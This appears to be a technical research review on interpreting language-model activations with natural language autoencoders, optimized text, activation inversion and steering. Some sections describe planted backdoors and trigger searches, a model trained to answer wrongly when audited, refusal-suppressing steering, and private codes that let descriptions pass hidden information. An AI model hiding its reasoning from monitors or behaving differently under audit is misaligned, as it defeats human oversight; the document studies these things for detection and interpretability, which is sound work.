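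The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied contain many false statements, and training did not reduce the rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and confirming findings by other methods.

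One such confirmation came from a couplet written by Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was about to write the second line, the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model uses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that automated auditors using NLAs identified the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12–15% of attempts without access to its training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without NLAs.

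### Private codes

A good reconstruction can't show that the words have their usual meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a relabelling argument. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that swaps words consistently, for instance by exchanging "dog" and "cat" in every description. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, the output is unchanged:

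$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = R(z)$$

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but anyone who reads the descriptions as English will be wrong about every dog and cat.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that ordinary training can produce such conventions. The experiments used short stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the true content was always known. To test whether the reconstruction depended on a statement, Dingeto replaced the statement with a false alternative, or a different one, and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. A statement that the reconstruction depends on is called *grounded*, even if it is false. For example, if the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the object is a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to treat "mirror" as meaning lamp, the two models share a private code in which the word is grounded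 but false.

Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. In the slots that carried them, the share of grounded statements exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. Reconstruction scores were still between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the marketplace scenes, one code appeared in a slot whose content the activation could not have contained, so the pair was using the sentence to pass other information.

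To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the coded slots, the share of grounded statements fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True statements remained grounded, so the drop wasn't due to the new reconstructor being worse overall. Training the verbalizers on correct descriptions first did not prevent the codes.

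Paraphrasing might not reveal this kind of code either. A French translation would turn "mirror" into "miroir", and a reconstructor that can process French could still treat it as meaning "lamp". The tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are therefore better evidence against codes hidden in style or word order than against false statements the reconstructor has learned to use.

GCG and EPO can't create a private code in this sense, because the model that reads their text is the one under study and its weights don't change. Gibberish is safer evidence in that respect, because its effect on the feature is measured in the model itself, while the effect of an NLA's description depends partly on the reconstructor.

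### False descriptions in real models

The evidence for codes in real language models is weaker. In Pythia-160M, Dingeto found that 48% of the words an NLA produced were grounded but only 6% were true. A code would produce this pattern, but near misses could contribute to it, because a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle may still help the reconstructor recover the right topic. Denamganaï tested the public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B by comparing each NLA's own reconstructor with an outside one. Gemma's reconstructor did better with its NLA's descriptions than the outside one did, which suggests private conventions. Qwen's reconstructor had no such advantage.

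The Qwen NLA has a different problem. Dingeto measured a reconstruction score of 0.84 but found that only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions were grounded. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7%. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The score seems to come from the general subject, and most of the details seem to contribute little to it.

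Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on philosophical grounds in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, and that reconstruction requires only identification. Denamganaï measured the gap between identification and accurate description, using about 95 real conversations for each model. A language model read an NLA's description and had to choose the true account of a conversation from several that differed in one or two details, such as "copyright" for "trademark". On a scale from 0% (the result with shuffled evidence) to 100% (perfect), it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen.

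How plausible a description is may depend more on the verbalizer's starting point than on the activation. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers initialized an NLA to make implausible claims. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

The descriptions still have some value. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text. The descriptions brought out information that the model had but did not report when given the text.

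However, after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for reconstruction may displace information useful to an auditor. They then rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they used it only for a final 50 rounds. The reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes an NLA's claims about what the model is thinking.

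## Whether matching the whole activation removes the ambiguity

In Pythia-12B, an activation has 5,120 entries. A search that maximizes one feature constrains only one number computed from those entries, while a search that reproduces a recorded activation constrains every entry. In the second search, any movement in directions that natural text never uses also increases the error. If gibberish results from the freedom that maximization leaves, matching the whole activation should remove most of that freedom.

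### Counting the constraints

A feature's value stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so on average about $4 \times 10^{51}$ of the $2 \times 10^{56}$ possible twelve-token texts share each one. A whole activation stored the same way has $2^{81{,}920}$ possible settings, far more than there are texts, so every text could have its own activation.

Images are different because they are continuous and have many more values than the later layers of a network. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give the general count. If an input has $d$ values, and small changes to it can move the activation in $r$ independent directions, then

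$$d - r$$

independent small changes leave the activation nearly the same. For a single feature, $r$ is at most 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a search that matches all 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet classifier leaves at least 149,528 free directions.

A search also rarely matches its target exactly, and a common measure of closeness can make a poor match look good. Take a target $h^*$ of length 100 and a match $h$ of the same length, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Since $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.436$,

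$$h = 0.9\,h^* + 43.6\,u$$

where $u$ is some direction of length 1 perpendicular to $h^*$. A feature that lies along $u$ has a value of 0 on the target and 43.6 on the match. In 5,120 dimensions, a vector of length 100 typically has a component of only about 1.4 along a random direction, so 43.6 is an enormous value. A cosine similarity of 0.99 still allows a difference of 14, and 0.999 allows 4.5.

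The distance between the two vectors is a safer measure, because it limits the error on every feature at once. For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$|v \cdot h - v \cdot h^*| \le \lVert h - h^* \rVert$$

In the example the distance is 44.7, so the guarantee is nearly useless. It gets steadily stronger as the distance shrinks, and at a distance of zero every feature has exactly the right value.

### Recovering the exact text

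When the optimized input is text, an exact match to the target activation identifies the input that produced it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model of the usual design gives different prompts different activations at the last token, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

The proof takes two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

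$$D(\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(s) - h_\theta(s') \rVert^2$$

The model's operations are all smooth enough to make $D$ a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for instance by making an attention head copy information from the first position where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of landing where $D$ is zero. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once. They also show that gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so training preserves the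 result.

They also looked for counterexamples. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same activation in any model or layer they tested.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this result to recover a prompt one token at a time, which is possible because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, keeps it, and moves on to the second. For 20 tokens and a 50,000-token vocabulary, this takes at most a million trials, though there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, including ten random strings of tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each.

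SIPIT needs the activation at every position, but searches for optimized text often have only one vector to match. By the theorem, the last-token vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding that prompt efficiently to future work. HardPrompts, an older gradient-based search for approximate prompts, recovered none of the test prompts.

Słowikowski and Majewski, who also used the activations at every position, show that a search can fail even when the answer is unique. Their method adjusts a continuous vector at each position and then checks the tokens nearest to it. With a limit of 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of 450 passages exactly. They reached 97.5% on 200 passages with 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps. With the 2,000-candidate limit, 417 of the 542 wrong tokens began with a space, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and",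 "of" and the comma. The embeddings of common tokens lie close together, so a small error can select the wrong one. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably.

The search caused these failures, not ambiguity in the activations, since SIPIT made no errors on 100 passages of the same kind. The search can also detect these failures. Słowikowski and Majewski found that the accumulated error at the end of a passage was about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token was wrong.

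Exact inversion removes the ambiguity but helps little with interpretation. It recovers the text that produced the activation, whether that was a sentence or gibberish, and the researcher who recorded the activation usually has that text already. The theorem also applies to paraphrases, which never have exactly the same activation. If a model treats two texts as equivalent, their activations can only be close, so a search can reveal these equivalences only through approximate matches.

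### Why uniqueness says little about near matches

The theorem guarantees only that the distance between two prompts' activations is above zero, so it could be as small as a billionth. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT tolerates errors in the activations, but only those smaller than half the gap between the two closest candidates. That gap can be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of their 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

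von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured the gaps in Llama 3 and Qwen models. One of the measures divides the distance between two activations by the number of positions at which the prompts differ, then looks at the pairs with the lowest values. These are prompts that differ in many tokens while their activations stay close, which is what a search for an approximate match would find. The values fell as prompts got longer. Rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits made a small number of prompts indistinguishable, mostly in deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had rounded the model's weights instead.)

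Natural texts with similar activations may also have no obvious connection. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found the ten texts, out of 2,048, whose activations in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B were closest by cosine similarity to those of a web page about training for ice climbing. The ten seemed to have little to do with the page or with one another. Yet seven of them were also among the ten closest in a layer of an entirely different model, so the similarity was not an accident of one model. This is only one example, and the nearest of 2,048 texts may not be very near, but it suggests that a target and its match may be connected even when a reader can't see how.

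In a language model, a search may match the last token's activation at layer 10 perfectly and still leave the earlier tokens' activations different. Layer 11 also uses those earlier activations, so it can compute something different for the last token. Matching one vector guarantees the same next-token prediction only if the vector comes from the last layer. At any other layer, the search has to match the activations at every position to guarantee this.

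### Images that match but that nobody can recognize

Image and sound networks provide the best evidence of what near matches look like. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, named their matched inputs "model metamers", after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They began with random noise and changed it over 24,000 steps to minimize

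$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ holds all of a layer's activations for a photograph and $A'$ holds those for the new image. They kept an image only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to match the photograph's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training examples, and the network had to put both in the same class. The matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1.

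The researchers did this for 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "bear", "clock" and "truck". Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. On ordinary photographs, people in an earlier laboratory version of the task were right 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least as well.

Metamers from early layers looked like the original photographs. People recognized fewer of the metamers from deeper layers, and their accuracy on those from the last layers was close to chance for all ten standard networks tested, though the networks still classified the images correctly. Many of the last-layer images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise to people trying to identify a word.

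This is strong evidence that matching a whole layer doesn't guarantee a meaningful input. It does guarantee that the activations in all later layers match too, because each layer in these networks depends only on the one before. Activations in earlier layers generally don't match. If "encodes" refers to what later layers use, the noise and the photograph of a bear are practically the same input. But the noise doesn't help show what the network responds to in natural images, which is another thing "encodes" can mean.

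Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to fool it, made the metamers much easier to recognize. Training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those most resistant to attack did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search, as in feature visualization, helped less than adversarial training. Feather and colleagues otherwise avoided such penalties because they hide how far a network's invariances differ from people's.

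Other networks couldn't recognize most of the late-layer metamers either. Their accuracy on a given set of metamers closely predicted people's accuracy. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that both people and other networks detect.

If that is right, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognize. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by optimizing one image for several networks in turn, switching every ten steps. With a set of four convolutional networks, images matched at 80% of the networks' depth were recognizable again. A set of adversarially trained convolutional networks gave even clearer images. Recognition of late-layer images averaged about 42% across the test networks, compared with less than 20%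 in most earlier experiments.

The approach did not work for every kind of network. Four standard vision transformers, the networks here most like language models, produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognizable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition only with other networks and image-quality scores, and judged by eye whether people could recognize the images. Feather and colleagues found a correlation that makes networks a reasonable substitute for people, but they had not tested it on images optimized for several networks.

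It is uncertain how much of this applies to text. A search can adjust an image in far more ways than it can adjust a short prompt, and exact metamers can't exist for text if the injectivity theorem holds. Near matches can still exist, and a search over tokens could find gibberish among them. Matching activations in several language models might filter out some of the gibberish, but not any that works through accidental overlaps the models share.

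### Targets that no text produces

The target doesn't have to come from a text. Researchers often *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations as it runs, and they want to know which prompt would have the same effect. The vector is usually the difference between two average activations, such as the average on German text minus the average on English text.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activation that steering produces. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one almost never lands on another. The proof extends the argument of Nikolaou and colleagues, and covers both random vectors and vectors computed as differences of averages. Someone could choose a vector that turns one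 prompt's activation into another's, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

The theorem is a weaker objection to searching for an equivalent prompt than it seems. Moving an activation by a billionth would almost surely also leave it with no prompt that produces it, and nobody would call the result unnatural. The strength of the objection depends on how far steered activations are from the nearest activation that text produces. Mishra and colleagues say they plan to study this distance, but their proof does not determine it.

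Their experiments give a partial answer. They steered three small models with two kinds of vector, one that stops the model from refusing requests and one that gives it an "evil" persona, and ran SIPIT on the steered activations. It failed at the first token every time, because even the closest token's activation was far from the target. When they chose the closest token at each position anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as it would without steering.

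One would expect that outcome if the steering vector is short compared with the distances between tokens. Suppose a prompt's activation has length 100 and the steering vector, perpendicular to it, has length 10. The original prompt then has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the steered target. A search that weighs all directions equally may find nothing better and so return a text that lacks the property the researcher cared about. Scoring texts only on the steering direction would avoid this, but would mean maximizing a single feature again.

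SIPIT is also a narrow test, because it covers only prompts of the same length and must match every position from the first token on. Mishra and colleagues tried longer prompts by adding up to 64 example exchanges. With enough examples, the model behaved more as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so the same behaviour can come from quite different activations.

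Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, had more success by matching activations only at the fixed chat-format tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, at four layers. The target was the effect of a vector that makes a model answer in German. Akar used GCG to find 20 tokens that would reproduce this effect when added to the end of an English prompt. The table shows how often Gemma 2 2B then answered in German, out of 30 prompts.

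| Method | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| Steering vector added at the same tokens | 90.0% |
| Text that matches the steered activations | 86.7% |
| Text that matches only the cosine similarity with the steering direction | 53.3% |
| Text optimized to make the answer start with a German phrase | 36.7% |

In three other models, the matching text worked on 97% to 100% of prompts. So text can reproduce most of a steering vector's effect without reproducing its activations exactly. The second and third rows also somewhat support the constraint-counting argument, since the cosine method fixes one number per layer and the matching method fixes every number in the layer's activation. This comparison is only suggestive because it used 30 prompts and one model.

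A closer match did not always work better. Akar also optimized 20 continuous vectors in place of tokens, which brought the activations closer to the target than any tokens did. In Qwen3-1.7B, these vectors produced German answers on only 70% of prompts, compared with 96.7% for tokens, because the model often returned nothing. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens produced no German answers.

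Texts that match an activation about equally well can also differ in how well they generalize. Akar searched for one text that would work on 20 prompts in Gemma 2 2B. It worked on 90% of those prompts and 73% of 30 new ones, but on only 5% of the original prompts in the larger Gemma 2 9B. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the half-finished text as readable language, and the search continued from there. The result worked on 97% of the new prompts, and on all of them in the larger model. Akar found no significant difference in how closely the two final texts matched the target, so a researcher could not have told from the matching error alone which text depended on the quirks of one model.

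Averaging over many matches may help. For each of the 30 prompts, Akar measured how the optimized text changed the activations and used that change as a new steering vector. At double strength, these vectors produced German answers 63% of the time when each prompt got its own, and 80% of the time when every prompt got the average of all 30. A likely reason is that the texts all push the activation towards German, while their other effects differ and partly cancel out.

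## Controls that separate the two readings

Optimized text can activate a feature strongly, read well or closely match a recorded activation without reflecting what the feature normally responds to. On one reading, it activates the feature through the same patterns that activate it in natural text, and on the other, through directions or overlaps that natural text hardly uses. To separate these readings, a researcher needs experiments for which they predict different results. The table lists eight controls and what each reading predicts.

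| Control | If the text shows what the feature normally responds to | If the search exploits unused directions or overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Same search on random directions | Random directions give less fluent text with no clear theme | Random directions give similar text |
| Same search on an untrained network | Only the trained network's text groups different words by meaning | Both networks give similar text |
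| Many independent starts | Different wordings of one theme | No theme, or the same odd tokens every time |
| Pruning and replacing tokens | The tokens that matter have substitutes with related meanings | They have unrelated substitutes or none |
| Other active features | Mostly those active on the dataset examples | Many unrelated ones |
| Effect on later layers | Removing the feature changes the output as it does on natural text | Removing it has a different effect or almost none |
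| Transfer to another model or SAE | The text activates the matching feature | It hardly activates it |
| Label written from the text alone | The label predicts activations on unseen natural text | It predicts no better than another feature's label |

Each of these results can also come about for other reasons, so the details of how a researcher runs the control matter.

### Targets with little or nothing to find

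The random-direction control for a neuron replaces the neuron's input weights with random numbers of the same overall size and repeats the search with the same number of runs and steps. EPO also activates random directions strongly, so comparing activation alone is not useful. Researchers can instead compare activation at normal fluency, and ask people who don't know which texts came from the real neuron whether they see a theme. Some random targets will produce sensible phrases, because a random direction overlaps slightly with many real features and the search may settle on one of them. The control therefore needs dozens of random targets.

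An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one but has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this baseline to test labels written from dataset examples. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activated the latent. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

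For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a version that received a new random vector for every token, so no token had a consistent embedding. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

The labels were probably right about the random networks. Even a network with random weights passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find latents that respond to a single token, which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks were typically active on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth. In the trained network, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens.

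Optimized text could cause the same confusion. If a latent in a random network is active only on "river", a good search will return "river", which describes the latent correctly even though the latent reflects no learning. Readable text from an untrained network therefore doesn't show that the search is misleading, but it does mean that readability isn't evidence of learned structure and that features which group different words together are more informative.

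The control's results also depend on which weights the researcher randomizes. One version that Heap and colleagues tested kept the trained embeddings, so related words still entered the network as similar vectors. A random neuron in such a network might respond to several related words even though no layer had learned to connect them. Comparing this version with a fully random network would show how much of a theme comes from the embeddings. In both cases the fluency penalty has to come from the trained model, because a random network's predictions carry no information about fluency. Thompson and colleagues note that EPO allows this if the two models use the same tokens.

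In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. SAEs with random directions or activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Other scores do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured how well latents matched concepts that people had marked in photographs. The matching scores dropped sharply when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs, and another measure, TAPAScore, dropped to nearly zero. This is probably because these scores start from a fixed list of concepts, while a free-form label can fit any latent that responds to something simple.

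### Repeating the search and editing the text

Under both readings, some tokens should recur across separate runs, because a token that exploits an accidental overlap can raise the activation in every run. Recurrence supports the first reading only if the recurring tokens are related in meaning. Running the same search on other features shows which tokens recur whatever the target is. Cardoso and colleagues found that the gradient favours certain common tokens more than chance would explain, and undervalues others, mostly punctuation and formatting, even when they would raise the activation. If sixty runs share this bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs were independent.

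Rakotonirina and colleagues required the continuation to stay identical when they pruned a prompt. Almost any deletion changes a feature's activation at least slightly, so a researcher pruning text for a feature has to choose a tolerance, such as 90% of the starting value. The starting length also matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues used ten tokens because longer prompts only added useless tokens and shorter ones usually failed to produce the continuation.

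Pruning won't remove a token that activates the feature through an accidental overlap. To find such tokens, the researcher can put the ones that survive pruning into ordinary sentences. If "canine" is a real clue to a "dog" feature, it should also raise the feature's activation in a sentence about a vet. If it works only beside the odd tokens that the search found, its effect is little evidence of how the feature behaves in natural text.

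### Following the activation through the model

The path-similarity check for image networks has a counterpart for text. The researcher measures how much the set of SAE latents active on the optimized text overlaps with the set active on natural passages. These passages should match the optimized text's activation of the target as closely as possible, and should include computer code and lists, which share some surface features with gibberish. If the target activates on the optimized text because of interference between features, that text should also activate many unrelated latents whose directions overlap with the target's.

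This control can also mislead. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that SAEs can readily characterize inputs unlike the training data, but also that transformers infer "input-decoupled" units of meaning from such inputs. A latent for music may therefore be active on gibberish that contains nothing about music. A stronger test, suggested by asymmetric dependence, is to disable the earlier features behind the target's response to natural text and see whether its response to the optimized text disappears too.

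To compare effects on later layers, the researcher sets the feature to zero while the model processes optimized text and natural text, and records how the next-token probabilities change in each case. Part of any agreement between the two results is automatic, because a neuron adds the same direction to the activation whatever text activates it. Apart from rescaling, its direct contribution to the logits is therefore the same for both kinds of text, and only the effects that pass through later layers can differ. Optimized text also tends to push a feature above its natural range, so the researcher should lower it to a value that natural text produces before making the comparison.

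To test transfer, the researcher finds the feature in a second model that best tracks the target feature on natural text, then measures it on the optimized text. If it stays inactive, the two features may simply match only in part. If it activates, the evidence is weak when both models learned from the same data, since they may share accidental overlaps. Retraining the SAE on the same model takes less computation, but it can expose only quirks of the original SAE, not those of the model, because the model's activations stay the same.

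### Scoring a label on unseen text

In the last control, someone who has seen only the optimized text writes a label for the feature. A judge, usually a language model, then uses the label to predict which natural passages activate the feature, reading only passages that were not used in the search. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, scores ordinary labels this way. The judge answers "active" or "inactive" for each passage, and the score is the share of answers that are correct.

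The choice of passages can distort this score. If only 2% of them activate the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 98%, so active and inactive passages should be about equally common. The active ones should also include weak and moderate activations, because otherwise a label that fits only the strongest passages will look complete.

Scoring a label written from dataset examples shows how high a score the feature allows, and scoring one written from text optimized for a different feature shows how much the judge gets right through luck or vague wording. All the labels have to go through the same pipeline, because pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

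Of the eight controls, this one most directly tests whether optimized text shows what a feature responds to in natural text. But a low score could also mean that the optimized text contains a real trigger that is rare in natural text, or that the person writing the label missed the clue.

### Planted triggers in an image network

These controls lack a known answer, but a researcher can create one by training a network to respond to a chosen pattern. Security researchers call this trained response a backdoor or trojan. The researcher can then check whether a search recovers the pattern.

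Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 classifier by fine-tuning it on data that included a few altered or relabelled images. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify the image as "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as elephant-skin texture, which led to "ice cream". The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which led to "cicada". The pasted pictures worked on 92–98% of test images, the styles on 82–100% and the everyday objects on only 31–43%.

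The researchers then used nine methods to synthesize images for each affected class. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met that method's objective. For each method, 100 people saw the images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none succeeded with the style triggers. The method of Olah and colleagues, which represents an image as a sum of waves, showed no convincing success, but maximizing the same class outputs using images generated by a small network was among the best approaches. Both searches had the same target and classifier, so what people could learn depended heavily on how the search represented its images.

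Visualizing neurons inside the network worked less well than visualizing the output. Casper and colleagues ran the network on ordinary photographs, doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, and chose the ten neurons that most raised the output for the affected class. This procedure finds neurons that matter for the class, many of which may have nothing to do with the trigger. Casper and colleagues also suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across several neurons.

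A method can fail this test even if its search didn't exploit anything unnatural. The "cicada" output still responds to cicadas, so an image of a cicada would be a correct visualization but a wrong answer in the survey. The multiple-choice format, however, made the task easier than real debugging, where nobody supplies a list containing the answer. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly, which should also make them easier to find.

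One of the best methods includes a control that researchers could adapt to text. Casper and colleagues point out that even when people can recognize what a synthetic image shows, it may affect the network through a hidden pattern. Their method therefore looks for natural images that the network represents similarly, pastes them into photographs and keeps the ones that cause the same mistake. For text, a researcher could look for corpus passages whose activations resemble those of the optimized text, then measure the feature's activation on them. If none activates the feature, the optimized text probably depends on something that natural text lacks.

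### The 2023 trojan detection competition

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest planted-trigger test for language models, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to produce 100 harmful strings, each in response to ten triggers. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", led to a harmful Linux command. Participants received all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

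The organizers scored two things. The first was whether a submitted text made the model produce the harmful string. The second was how closely the submissions resembled the planted triggers. If $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are the ten triggers planted for one harmful string, and $s$ stands for any text submitted for it, this second score was

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max_{s} B(s, t_j)$$

Here $B$ is BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each planted trigger is scored against the submission most like it. The table compares the winning entry with standard GCG, ARCA (a related search method), and random sentences in the style of the known triggers.

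| Method | Resemblance to planted triggers | Success in producing the string |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning entry | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning entry in the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition produced the harmful strings almost every time, but its texts resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, also developed EPO. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) reports that their searches elicited every string in their own tests, and that no participant identified the intended triggers.

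A better search would not have solved this. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. In the smaller model, it stayed at only about 33% of them and moved from the rest to nearby text that made the harmful string more probable. In the models from the competition's practice phase, it stayed at only 5.5%. The planted triggers were the real cause of the behaviour, in the sense that the organizers had trained the model on them, yet most were less effective than some nearby text. Straznickas and colleagues tried changing the objective to favour the intended triggers, without success.

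In the dispute about features, this is strong evidence that a text's success in producing an effect is almost no guide to whether it resembles the training inputs that produced the effect. But several details of the competition made recovery unusually hard. The organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches. The triggers were also arbitrary sentences unrelated to the harmful strings, so nothing in the language could lead a search from one to the other. When a model learns a feature from thousands of related passages, a search has many more right answers to find. BLEU also gives little credit for a paraphrase that uses different words.

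When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a text that would produce one harmful string, starting from the known trigger for a different string made the search much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They could not explain this, but it suggests that the triggers had something in common inside the model. The unintended texts may have worked partly through internal changes that the planting had made. Comparing activations on intended and unintended triggers would test this.

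A later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), revisits the competition and suggests that the gap between producing the string and recovering the trigger grows with model size. The competition results can't show whether it does, because the success rate was already close to its maximum for both models and no entry for either scored more than 17% for resemblance.

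### When the target is closer to the cause

Studies of planted triggers usually search for text that produces a particular output, but a model can produce the same output in many ways. In ContextBench's password tasks, where the planted behaviour is to answer science questions wrongly, Graham and colleagues saw the model reach wrong answers in several ways. Two of the optimized texts caused wrong answers without using the planted behaviour. One told the model to name an alphabet and all its letters, which distracted it from the question, and the other inserted a fill-in-the-blank question before the real one.

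The same study includes a more encouraging result for an internal target. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer wrongly when a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. When EPO raised the logits of wrong answers, GPT-4o could always tell the resulting texts from real triggers. The researchers then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO maximize activation along the probe's direction instead. The new texts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time.

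This is the best evidence from a planted test that optimized text can reveal what an internal direction responds to. Graham and colleagues don't quantify how close the texts came to the trigger, and training the probe required examples of the trigger. But the comparison with the output target suggests that the competition may understate how well searches on features work. The result also fits the poor results for inner neurons in the image benchmark, because Casper and colleagues chose those neurons for their effect on the output, while the probe learned to detect the trigger itself.

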